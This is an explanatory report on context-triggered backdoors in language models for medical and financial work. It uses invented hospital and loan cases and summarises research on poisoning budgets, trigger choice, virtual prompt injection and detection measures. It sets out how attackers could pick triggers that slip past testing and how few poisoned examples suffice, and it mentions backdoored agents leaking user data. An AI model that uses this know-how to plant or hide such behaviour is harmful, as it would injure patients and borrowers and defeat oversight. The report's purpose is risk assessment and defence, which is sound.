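# Backdoors triggered by medical or financial contexts: how feasible they are and how to weigh the risk

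## What a context-triggered backdoor is

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Researchers call the cue the trigger and the resulting behaviour the payload. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it. Attackers usually install a backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the model's training data.

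Backdoor poisoning began in image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels. Their classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had picked. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short, odd phrase before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. If a user suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, a model trained this way answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it.

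If a backdoor's trigger is an odd phrase, the attacker needs someone to type it while the model is in use. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. A context-triggered backdoor removes the need to control the inputs, because its trigger occurs naturally in a particular kind of work. For example, if the trigger is a drug name, hospital staff supply it when they enter clinical notes.

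*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) calls such triggers "semantic backdoors". In one of its examples, a model rates every review that contains a certain name as positive. The paper defines a backdoored model as a single model that supports two tasks. The model should give the correct answer unless the trigger is present, in which case it should give the attacker's answer. The paper adds that inputs with the trigger must be a small share of the total, because the two tasks conflict on those inputs and no model can be accurate at both.

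### Two invented cases

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read each patient's notes and list the findings a ward doctor should see first. The model correctly lists a poor kidney result in most cases, but leaves it out when the notes mention Tarvexil, an invented blood-pressure drug. The doctor reads the summary and continues a dose that the patient's kidneys cannot clear. The drug's name is the trigger, and the omission is the payload. When asked directly about Tarvexil, the model still answers correctly and includes the advice to monitor the kidneys.

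A bank uses a model to read small-business loan applications and recommend approval, refusal or closer review. When an application names Norbeck Machinery, an equipment dealer invented for this example, as the seller of what the loan will buy, the model recommends approval even if the repayments would exceed the applicant's income. Norbeck gets its money as soon as the bank issues the loan, and the bank takes the loss if the applicant defaults. The beneficiary is less obvious in the hospital case, but it could be an extortionist or a rival manufacturer.

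### How a model learns the link

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) to bring its output on each example closer to the desired one. Suppose some notes in the hospital's training set mention the drug Tarvexil and are paired with summaries that omit the kidney result, while many similar notes don't mention the drug and have proper summaries. Only the drug's name distinguishes the two groups, so the model can match the desired summaries in both by learning to omit the kidney result when the name appears.

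*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes backdoor training as minimizing the sum of two errors, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones. Its experiment trained a model on 400 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers, and 400 that lacked the trigger and were paired with refusals. Because the trigger very rarely occurs in natural text, the easiest way to reduce the poisoned error is to learn a shortcut from trigger to payload that ignores the rest of the input, while the clean examples preserve ordinary behaviour. A real drug's name does occur in natural text, so every clean note that mentions it trains the model against the shortcut.

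The contrast between training examples with the trigger and those without it can determine whether a model learns a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts.

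Their proposed explanation is a small regression model with two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training also penalises large changes to the model, and this favours crediting the task, the more prominent feature. Clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves only the name to explain it. The share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

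L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to about 76%. Clarke and colleagues compare this with Pavlovian conditioning. An animal that gets food after a bell and a light together may link the food to the bell, but if the bell also rings a few times without food, the animal links the food more strongly to the light.

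The formula does not explain every result. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the link from poisoned examples alone once there were about 50,000 of them. The language-model experiments also involved only small models and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Still, the hospital's own honest notes, thousands of them in the right format, could supply the contrast, and a trial run on a suspect batch alone could show no problem.

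### Who controls the data, and who might attack

A language model is trained in stages, and different people control the data at each. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The developer picks the sources but cannot read them all. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for a model with 520 billion parameters. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. This stage uses far less data, but of better quality. Most of it is example answers and people's comparisons of answers, and outside contractors often write it.

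After that, an organisation may fine-tune the model on its own material, such as a hospital's old notes and summaries or a bank's past loan files. The organisation controls this data, as does any firm it pays to label or clean it. A hospital that only writes instructions for a hosted model has no fine-tuning data to poison, but the model may still contain a backdoor planted at an earlier stage.

An outsider can attack pretraining by publishing text on the web and hoping that a developer collects it. This takes no special access because pretraining data includes personal websites and blog posts, as Anthropic points out. It can also take little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. But the outsider does not control which text the developer keeps or what training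 follows.

An insider or data supplier could be a contractor who writes post-training answers, a firm that labels clinical notes, or a loan officer who can edit old files and has a cousin at Norbeck. These attackers can write examples in exactly the format the model will process in use, but they have to get the examples past colleagues. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate contractors, and note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

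An attacker who supplies the finished model has the most power. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) assumes an attacker who can both poison the data and edit the weights directly, then distributes a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a semantic backdoor comes from the model's creator, because inputs unrelated to the model's normal task are hard to get into training just by publishing them. But that paper studied image classifiers and triggers unrelated to their task. A drug name in a clinical note is a normal input for a medical model, so the paper's reasoning does not rule out an outsider who publishes poisoned data.

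### What people confuse with a backdoor

If an attacker fills web pages with the false claim that Tarvexil is safe in kidney failure, a model that learns the claim will repeat it to anyone who asks. This is untriggered poisoning. The error needs no hidden cue, so a pharmacist can find it by asking whether the drug is safe in kidney failure. A context-triggered backdoor can be hard to distinguish from this kind of poisoning, because the drug's name is both the subject and the cue. The hospital case is a backdoor because the model answers direct questions about Tarvexil correctly and fails only when reporting a kidney result.

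Hidden instructions differ from backdoors because they leave the model's weights unchanged. For example, someone could put a sentence in a document attached to a loan application, directing the model to recommend approval. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and it works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Without the document, the model would treat the application normally, whereas the Norbeck backdoor would activate even on an honest form.

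False documents in a search database also leave the model unchanged. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. If someone adds a forged dosing guideline to the hospital's database, even a model without a backdoor will give bad advice based on it. The hospital can fix this by deleting the guideline, but it would have to change or replace the model to remove a backdoor.

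Accidental bias is the hardest to tell apart from a backdoor, because in both cases a cue in the input changes the answer. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four open models two versions of real US mortgage applications, changing only the neighbourhood and keeping the applicant's finances the same. Three of the four models denied the version from an area with a large minority population significantly more often. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from majority-Hispanic areas, but 34.0% of the same applications when the area was changed to a majority-White one.

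*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a medical example. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. The models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others. Neither study involved an attacker.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a result closer still to a backdoor. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model then gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and never when the user was on a road trip. The researchers had chosen the bad recipes on purpose, but the training data contained only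 recipes. The model passed the standard tests even though the whole subject of fish had become a cue for misaligned answers.

A bank that finds a pattern like these therefore cannot conclude that someone planted it. NIST cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without assumptions about the attack. Tests of the model can show that the cue changes the answer, but to find out why, the bank may have to investigate the data and the people who handled it.

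### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In the hospital example, it is the share of notes mentioning Tarvexil and containing a poor kidney result for which the summary omits that result. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports both rates for backdoored models that leak information through the tools they use. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration, each tested on 1,000 triggered queries. On 5,000 ordinary queries, the false activation rate ranged from 0.1% to 1.2%.

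A low false activation rate keeps a backdoor hidden. Suppose 100 of 100,000 notes with a poor kidney result mention Tarvexil. At an attack success rate of 95%, the backdoor would leave the result out of 95 summaries, and overall accuracy would hardly change. With a false activation rate of 1%, it would also leave the result out of about 1,000 other summaries, and somebody would probably notice.

Both numbers need a clean model's results for comparison, because unpoisoned models make mistakes too. In one of the tests by Clarke and colleagues, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Some papers instead report clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right, which was about 88% for Khilar's models. This measure is less specific because it counts every kind of mistake. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the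 model still behaves normally when the cue is similar but not identical to the trigger. In the hospital case, it would show whether patients on a similar drug are also at risk.

### What an assessor has to ask

A hospital, bank or insurer deciding how much to worry can work through the questions below in order, since a firm "no" to an early one may make the rest unnecessary. If it is worried about the supplier of a finished model, it can skip the questions about quantity and access, because the supplier controls both.

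1. What in our ordinary work could act as a trigger, and how often does it come up?
2. How many poisoned examples would an attacker need for that trigger and that payload?
3. Could that many get into the training data, and at which stage?
4. Would the backdoor still work after the training that follows?
5. What have experiments on medical or financial models shown so far?
6. Could we find the backdoor by testing, before the model goes into use or afterwards?
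7. If it went off, how much harm would it do before someone stepped in, and which safeguards are worth their cost?

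## Deciding what could set the backdoor off

A hospital or bank can start by asking what in its own inputs an attacker could use as a trigger. Researchers have tested rare strings, ordinary names or phrases, and whole subjects as triggers. These differ in who has to put them into the input, how often they occur there, and how likely a routine check is to include them.

### Strings, names and subjects

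*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) defines an explicit trigger as a unique or rare pattern that someone deliberately inserts into the input. The odd phrase in Khilar's experiment is an example. A loan applicant can easily insert one by typing a code into a free-text box on the form, but an outsider would find it hard to get one into a hospital's notes, because staff write those. Such a backdoor almost never fires by accident, so an ordinary test set won't reveal it. But each use leaves the trigger in a record, where a reader or a filter for unusual text can find it.

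If the trigger is an ordinary name or phrase, such as Tarvexil or Norbeck Machinery, nobody has to insert it, and the filter has nothing unusual to find. But the attacker loses control over when the backdoor fires, and how often it fires depends on where the model is used. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted how many exchanges in three collections of AI chats contained particular words. In WildChat, the largest, "explain" appeared in 5.3% of English exchanges, "inflation" in 0.25% and "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) in 0.004%. The researchers wanted an uncommon word for their own backdoor, so that users would rarely set it off by accident. But a word that is uncommon in general chats can be common in one workplace. If a bank uses a model to draft economic briefings, "inflation" will come up every day. A developer's general tests can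 therefore miss a trigger that the bank's own tests would set off repeatedly.

The trigger can be a voice rather than a word. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's natural voice as the trigger in speech-to-text models. They needed as little as two minutes of real recordings, which they supplemented with synthetic speech. One model produced the payload on 90.2% of the person's new recordings and another on 97.0%, with false activation rates of 1.7% and 0% on other speakers. A third model was much less selective, producing the payload on about 26% of the clips in one benchmark of other people's speech. In a hospital where doctors dictate their notes, the trigger could be a particular consultant's voice, and the written transcript would contain no trace of the trigger.

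An ordinary trigger can be at least as reliable as a rare one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a model ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but 10% of the time when it was a rare string injected into an unrelated task.

A whole subject, such as kidney disease or farm loans, is the broadest kind of trigger. Again, nobody has to do anything to set it off, and no particular word has to appear. A note about dialysis concerns kidney disease even if it never uses the phrase, so searching the input for suspicious words is little help. But the backdoor fires whenever the subject comes up, so any sensible set of test cases will set it off if the subject is one of the main ones in the work.

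### Virtual prompt injection

The standard demonstration of a subject as a trigger comes from Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. The attacker picks a subject and an instruction, for example "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model should then answer every question about Biden as if the user had typed that instruction after it. The researchers call the instruction a virtual prompt, because it never appears in the input. If T is the set of inputs on the subject and p is the virtual prompt, the model M should respond to an input x as follows:

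M(x) = the response to x followed by p, if x is in T

M(x) = the response to x alone, otherwise

The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions about Biden with slanted answers and leave out the instruction. The model must infer both the subject and how to treat it from these examples. The attacker needs no access to the finished model or its inputs. Yan and colleagues note that this is targeted poisoning and only loosely a backdoor, because the trigger is the real content of the question.

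The attack was tested on Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, by replacing 1% of its 52,000 fine-tuning examples. For each subject, another model judged the tone of the answers to 200 new questions.

| Subject | Negative answers, before and after negative poisoning | Positive answers, before and after positive poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | 82% → 97% |
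| Abortion | 10% → 32% | 35.5% → 73% |

The stronger model that wrote the slanted answers was about as negative when it was openly given the instruction (44%, 76.5% and 34%). Just 52 poisoned examples were enough to make 40% of the answers about Biden negative. Larger models were no less susceptible, since with a lighter method of fine-tuning, 33% of answers about Biden were negative for a model with 7 billion parameters and 40.5% for one with 65 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 29% after the researchers poisoned it through the company's fine-tuning service.

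The effect barely spread to related subjects. The model that Yan and colleagues had steered against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from zero. The one steered against OpenAI gave negative answers about DeepMind, a rival AI company, somewhat more often (11.5%, up from 6.2%), but its answers about Google hardly changed. A hospital that tests a model on one kidney drug may therefore learn little about how it answers questions about another.

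On a ten-point scale, the quality of answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, while the score on general questions fell from 5.1 to 5.0. An overall average would hide the drop on Biden. Reading the answers may not reveal the slant either, because the researchers found it hard to recognise without looking things up.

Honest training data about the trigger subject weakens the attack. In one test, where poisoned examples about Biden made up 0.5% of the data, raising the share of added honest examples about him from zero to 1% cut negative answers from 44.5% to 13%. A drug that a hospital's old notes hardly mention is therefore easier to use as a trigger than a common one. Clean examples strengthened the attack in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, but they did not contain the trigger.

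### Disparaging is easier than praising

Yan and colleagues assumed an attacker who slips a few examples into someone else's training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes an attacker who builds the model and can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. In more than 1,000 evaluations, it compares two attacks triggered by inserted words with three triggered by a subject, one of them virtual prompt injection. The subjects were again Biden, OpenAI and abortion, and the main model was Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023.

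A separate model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. Among attacks meant to make the answers more negative, virtual prompt injection averaged 0.37 or 0.48, depending on the format of the training answers, while attacks with inserted words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. The highest single score was 0.61, for another attack triggered by a subject, but that model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which any basic check would catch. Virtual prompt injection reached 0.53 with no loss on the exam.

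Attempts to make the answers more positive barely worked. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original, and some attempts made the answers more negative. Yan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern and suggested that the original model's answers were already too positive to improve much. Das and colleagues agree, but they also think that positive answers are harder to learn. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is less likely to produce a given text. For all three subjects, the positive training answers had a higher perplexity than the negative ones (7.24 against 5.39 for Biden), so the model had to change more to learn them.

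The scale exaggerates the difference. A score of 0 means no negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one can get the same score, and a model that starts at 0.13 has little room to improve even if it learns to praise. The figures for abortion in the table above also suggest that the starting point matters a great deal. Only 35.5% of the original answers were positive, and poisoning raised that share to 73%, a larger change than the same amount of poison produced in the negative direction.

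For a drug or a share, the usual pattern favours attackers who want to do damage. If a model already describes a drug favourably, its maker gains little from a backdoor that adds praise, but a rival could gain more from one that makes the drug sound dangerous. Similarly, a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, could gain more than a shareholder who wants it to rise. New products and companies may be the most exposed. Yan and colleagues suspect that it was easier to make the model disparage OpenAI than abortion because it had seen much less text about OpenAI during pretraining. By that reasoning, a newly approved drug would be an easier target than aspirin. Neither study tested drugs or shares, however.

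An attacker can also promote a product without praising it. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to recommend one brand whenever a request contained an ordinary category phrase, for example McDonald's for "fast food". With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked on 94% to 96% of triggered requests in three open models. A drug company would gain more from a model that names its product when a doctor asks for options than from one that describes the product more warmly. The payloads in the hospital and bank cases do not depend on tone.

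### Triggers made of a field's own terms

Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, uses sets of one to five ordinary terms from a field as triggers. The backdoor fires when all the terms in a set appear in the user's message, in any order. The model then looks up what the system has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker. The researchers tested triggers from three fields, suited to people who stream video, people who care for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. One medical trigger was the single word "donepezil", an Alzheimer's drug, and another was the pair "memory" and "care".

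The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In the medical field, single-word triggers worked on 94.5% to 96.4% of messages, depending on the model, and five-word triggers on 98.1% to 98.8%. The results in the other two fields were within half a percentage point of these. False activation rates were at most 0.3% for triggers of two or more words, compared with 0.8% to 1.2% for single words. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so the backdoor would not have stood out on that test.

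However, the false activation rates come from general questions rather than questions in the same field, so they do not show how often a carer who asks about a different dementia drug, or who writes "memory" without "care", would set off the backdoor. False activations could be much more common among a clinic's own questions, and the clinic might then notice them. The attacker also had the advantages of full control of the fine-tuning and 125,000 triggered training examples for each field. The study therefore shows that a model can learn such triggers reliably, but not that an outsider could plant one.

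Combinations make testing harder, because a tester who tries one word at a time never sets off a backdoor that needs two. A trigger can also keep working after the message that contained it. In Back-Reveal, the attacker's server sends back text with more terms from the field, and the model repeats them in its reply. Because those terms stay in the conversation, they can set off the backdoor again even if the user's next message contains no trigger.

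### Breadth against concealment

An attacker who wants to do a lot of harm needs a trigger that comes up often in the work, but such a trigger will also come up often in the test cases that a hospital or bank draws from that work. Suppose, as before, that the hospital has 100,000 notes with a poor kidney result and that the backdoor works on 95% of those that contain the trigger. Before using the model, the hospital checks its summaries of 500 notes with a poor kidney result. The shares in this table are invented.

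| Trigger | Share of notes with the trigger | Kidney results left out of 100,000 | Average number left out in the check of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvexil | 0.1% | 95 | 0.5 |
| A common drug | 2% | 1,900 | 9.5 |
| Any blood-pressure drug | 40% | 38,000 | 190 |

With the broadest trigger, the model fails on more than a third of the notes in the check, and the hospital rejects it. With Tarvexil as the trigger, the check will probably contain no affected notes, but the attacker hides only 95 results. The common drug should worry the hospital most, because the backdoor would hide 1,900 results in full use but cause only nine or ten failures in the 500 notes checked. Those failures look like an ordinary error rate of 2%, and nobody will see the pattern without sorting them by drug.

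The choice of payload can ease the attacker's dilemma. Anyone who compares the summary with the note can see that a kidney result is missing, but a slightly harsher tone is much harder to call an error, so an attacker who only wants to shift the tone can risk a broader trigger. A payload can also be so damaging that one case is enough. Krčo and colleagues make this point about a speech model that adds an instruction to transfer money. The backdoor does not have to fire every time, and firing less often may help to hide it.

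The lending case is closer to that extreme. Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications a year, of which 40 name Norbeck, and 12 of those applicants cannot afford the loan. At an attack success rate of 95%, the model wrongly recommends about 11 loans. If each is for $80,000 and the bank follows the recommendations, Norbeck receives nearly $900,000. A check of 500 applications would include one Norbeck application on average, and approving it would probably be correct, because most Norbeck applicants can afford the loan.

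Norbeck can also increase the number of cases by sending its customers to this bank, whereas a rival drugmaker cannot easily send kidney patients to a particular hospital. But each extra bad loan makes it easier for the bank to notice later that borrowers who bought from one dealer default more often than others. A trigger as broad as "equipment loans" would expose the attacker much sooner, because approvals would jump across a whole line of business.

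When a hospital or bank ranks possible triggers, it can therefore give low priority to rare strings if no outsider writes any of the input. It can do the same for the main subjects of its work if the payload would be a plain error and its tests cover those subjects. That leaves many names, such as those of drugs, devices, employers and dealers, that each appear in a small share of cases. The names to examine first are those for which a single wrong output could injure a patient or lead to a large payment.

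## Estimating how many poisoned examples are needed

Once a hospital or bank knows which names could act as triggers, it can ask how much poisoned data an attacker would need to build a backdoor on one of them. Researchers state this poisoning budget either as a count of examples or as a share of the training data. The difference matters because training datasets keep growing, and an attacker has to produce more poisoned examples for larger datasets only if the attack needs a fixed share of the data.

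### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

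Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare string as the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

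The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that perplexity in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The threshold for this payload therefore seems to be only a little above 100 documents for models of that size.

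Souly and colleagues also tried a payload that leaves the text coherent. They continued pretraining a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included documents that switched from English to German after the trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were bunched together. A model learns from its data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. When the researchers filled whole batches of 1,024 examples with poison, the attack took four batches, or about 4,000 examples, to reach a high success rate. They suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload and one way of mixing the data.

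### Converting between counts, tokens and shares

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13-billion-parameter model trained on. The table compares this share with the older assumption of 0.1%.

| Training data | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
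| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens (520 billion parameters) | 0.000004% | 6.5 million |

The last row uses the estimate that NIST cites for a very large model. It is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues did not train anything near that size. But it shows how much depends on which assumption is right, because one person can write 250 documents, while producing 6.5 million would take a major operation.

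The same percentage can also describe very different amounts of work. In a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples, 0.1% is 52 short question-and-answer pairs. Documents also vary in size, and Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. Anthropic thinks attackers are limited more by the difficulty of getting data into the training set than by the number of examples they need.

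### Why the count can matter more than the share

A rare string hardly ever occurs in clean text, so training on clean documents does little to undo what the model learned about that string from the poisoned ones. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, further clean training weakened the German backdoor only slowly. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text they are trained on.

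Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker poisons, and α the strength of the trigger, meaning how far it shifts an input. The weakest trigger that reaches a chosen attack success rate follows one of two rules:

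α ∝ π^(−1/2), if the neuron can only reweight fixed features of the input

α ∝ π^(−1/4), if it can learn a new feature

In the second case, the neuron learns a feature that responds to the square of the trigger's strength. Training gives that feature a weight proportional to πα², so its effect on a triggered input grows as πα⁴, compared with πα² for fixed features. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong to have the same effect with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong with feature learning. Tests on image data matched both scaling rules. On handwritten digits with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

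This explains only part of the result. The share still appears in the second rule, so a fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset would need a gradually stronger trigger. It is also unclear what the strength of a trigger like a drug's name would be. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) argues that a single example can be enough for some simple models. Such proofs rule out any general law that a small number of poisoned examples must fail, but they do not predict how many a backdoor in a language model would need.

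Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, relate harm to the poisoned share, which can look like a contradiction of the constant count. They model how much poison worsens a language model on clean text:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the training runs. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 if poison changes the training objective smoothly, but their own runs gave values that were not whole numbers. They attribute this to data in which rare examples contain much of the information. In their simplified model, the exponent a also depends on how many clean examples cover each feature. In one worked case, a is 0.5 when each feature has only a few clean examples and 1 when each has plenty. Cutting ε to a hundredth then cuts Δ to a tenth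 when a is 0.5 and to a hundredth when a is 1.

The theory doesn't contradict the constant count, because Halder and colleagues measured general quality, not attack success. If 250 documents keep working as the dataset grows, their share of it shrinks, and so should the damage to general quality that might have alerted defenders. The model also suggests that a thinly covered subject is more exposed because one poisoned example can outweigh the clean ones when a feature has only a few.

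### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as it did when a model learned to answer Michael in German. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in other settings. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete 19th-century name. After this training, at most 10% of the model's answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. The figure rose to 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names. In an image classifier, adding 9,000 clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on kinds of digits the classifier had never seen poisoned.

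The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones for the backdoor to work. In the German experiment, the model produced no German when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. When they replaced only half of the lists, the backdoor was weaker but still worked. A hospital therefore can't count on diluting a suspect batch with more of its own notes.

Even with a lot of clean data, a minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to answer in German. Clarke and colleagues propose a formula in which the share of the behaviour that carries over cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is, where n_p is the number of poisoned examples. With their illustrative c of 1,500, that limit is 14% for 250 poisoned examples and 77% for 5,000.

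### When clean data gets in the way

Clean examples that contain the trigger weaken a backdoor, as Yan and colleagues found with honest answers about Joe Biden. This is the main reason to be careful about assuming that a context-triggered backdoor needs the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset. Unlike a rare string, a common drug appears in more clean text as the dataset grows. A backdoor triggered by that drug could therefore need more poisoned examples in a larger dataset, though nobody has measured this in pretraining.

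Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on 20,000 old notes with a poor kidney result. At the rates assumed earlier, 20 of them mention Tarvexil and 400 mention the common drug. An attacker who can only alter existing summaries has at most 20 Tarvexil examples, fewer than most successful attacks have used. Adding invented notes would get around this limit, but Tarvexil would then be far more common in the training data than in the pharmacy's records, and a simple count would reveal the discrepancy. With the common drug, the attacker has enough notes, but every summary left unaltered trains the model against the backdoor.

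The bank is more vulnerable. Suppose it trains on 100,000 past applications, of which 200 name Norbeck, and it refused 60 of those 200 because the loans were unaffordable. If a loan officer changes the 60 refusals to approvals, no example in the data contradicts the backdoor, because the other 140 Norbeck applications were already approved. Refusals involving other dealers help the model link approval to Norbeck. A backdoor may thus need fewer poisoned examples when its trigger already usually appears with the decision the attacker wants than when it has to outweigh unaltered examples that contradict it.

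### Counts measured in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found that the count also mattered most in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When the payload was a switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed an attack success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. They fitted this formula to the results:

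S = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

S is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset, and b is the number of poisoned examples. Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate by only about 17%. The formula is more reliable for this trend than for the exact counts, because its rounded constants give 32 and 37 poisoned examples, fewer than were needed in the actual runs.

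The training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate can therefore make a hospital's model somewhat harder to poison, but the model will also learn more slowly from clean notes.

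Other simple backdoors have needed similar numbers. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models to begin their answer to a triggered request with "Sure". This worked almost every time after about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a small classifier had a measurable effect from 15 examples and worked almost every time at 50.

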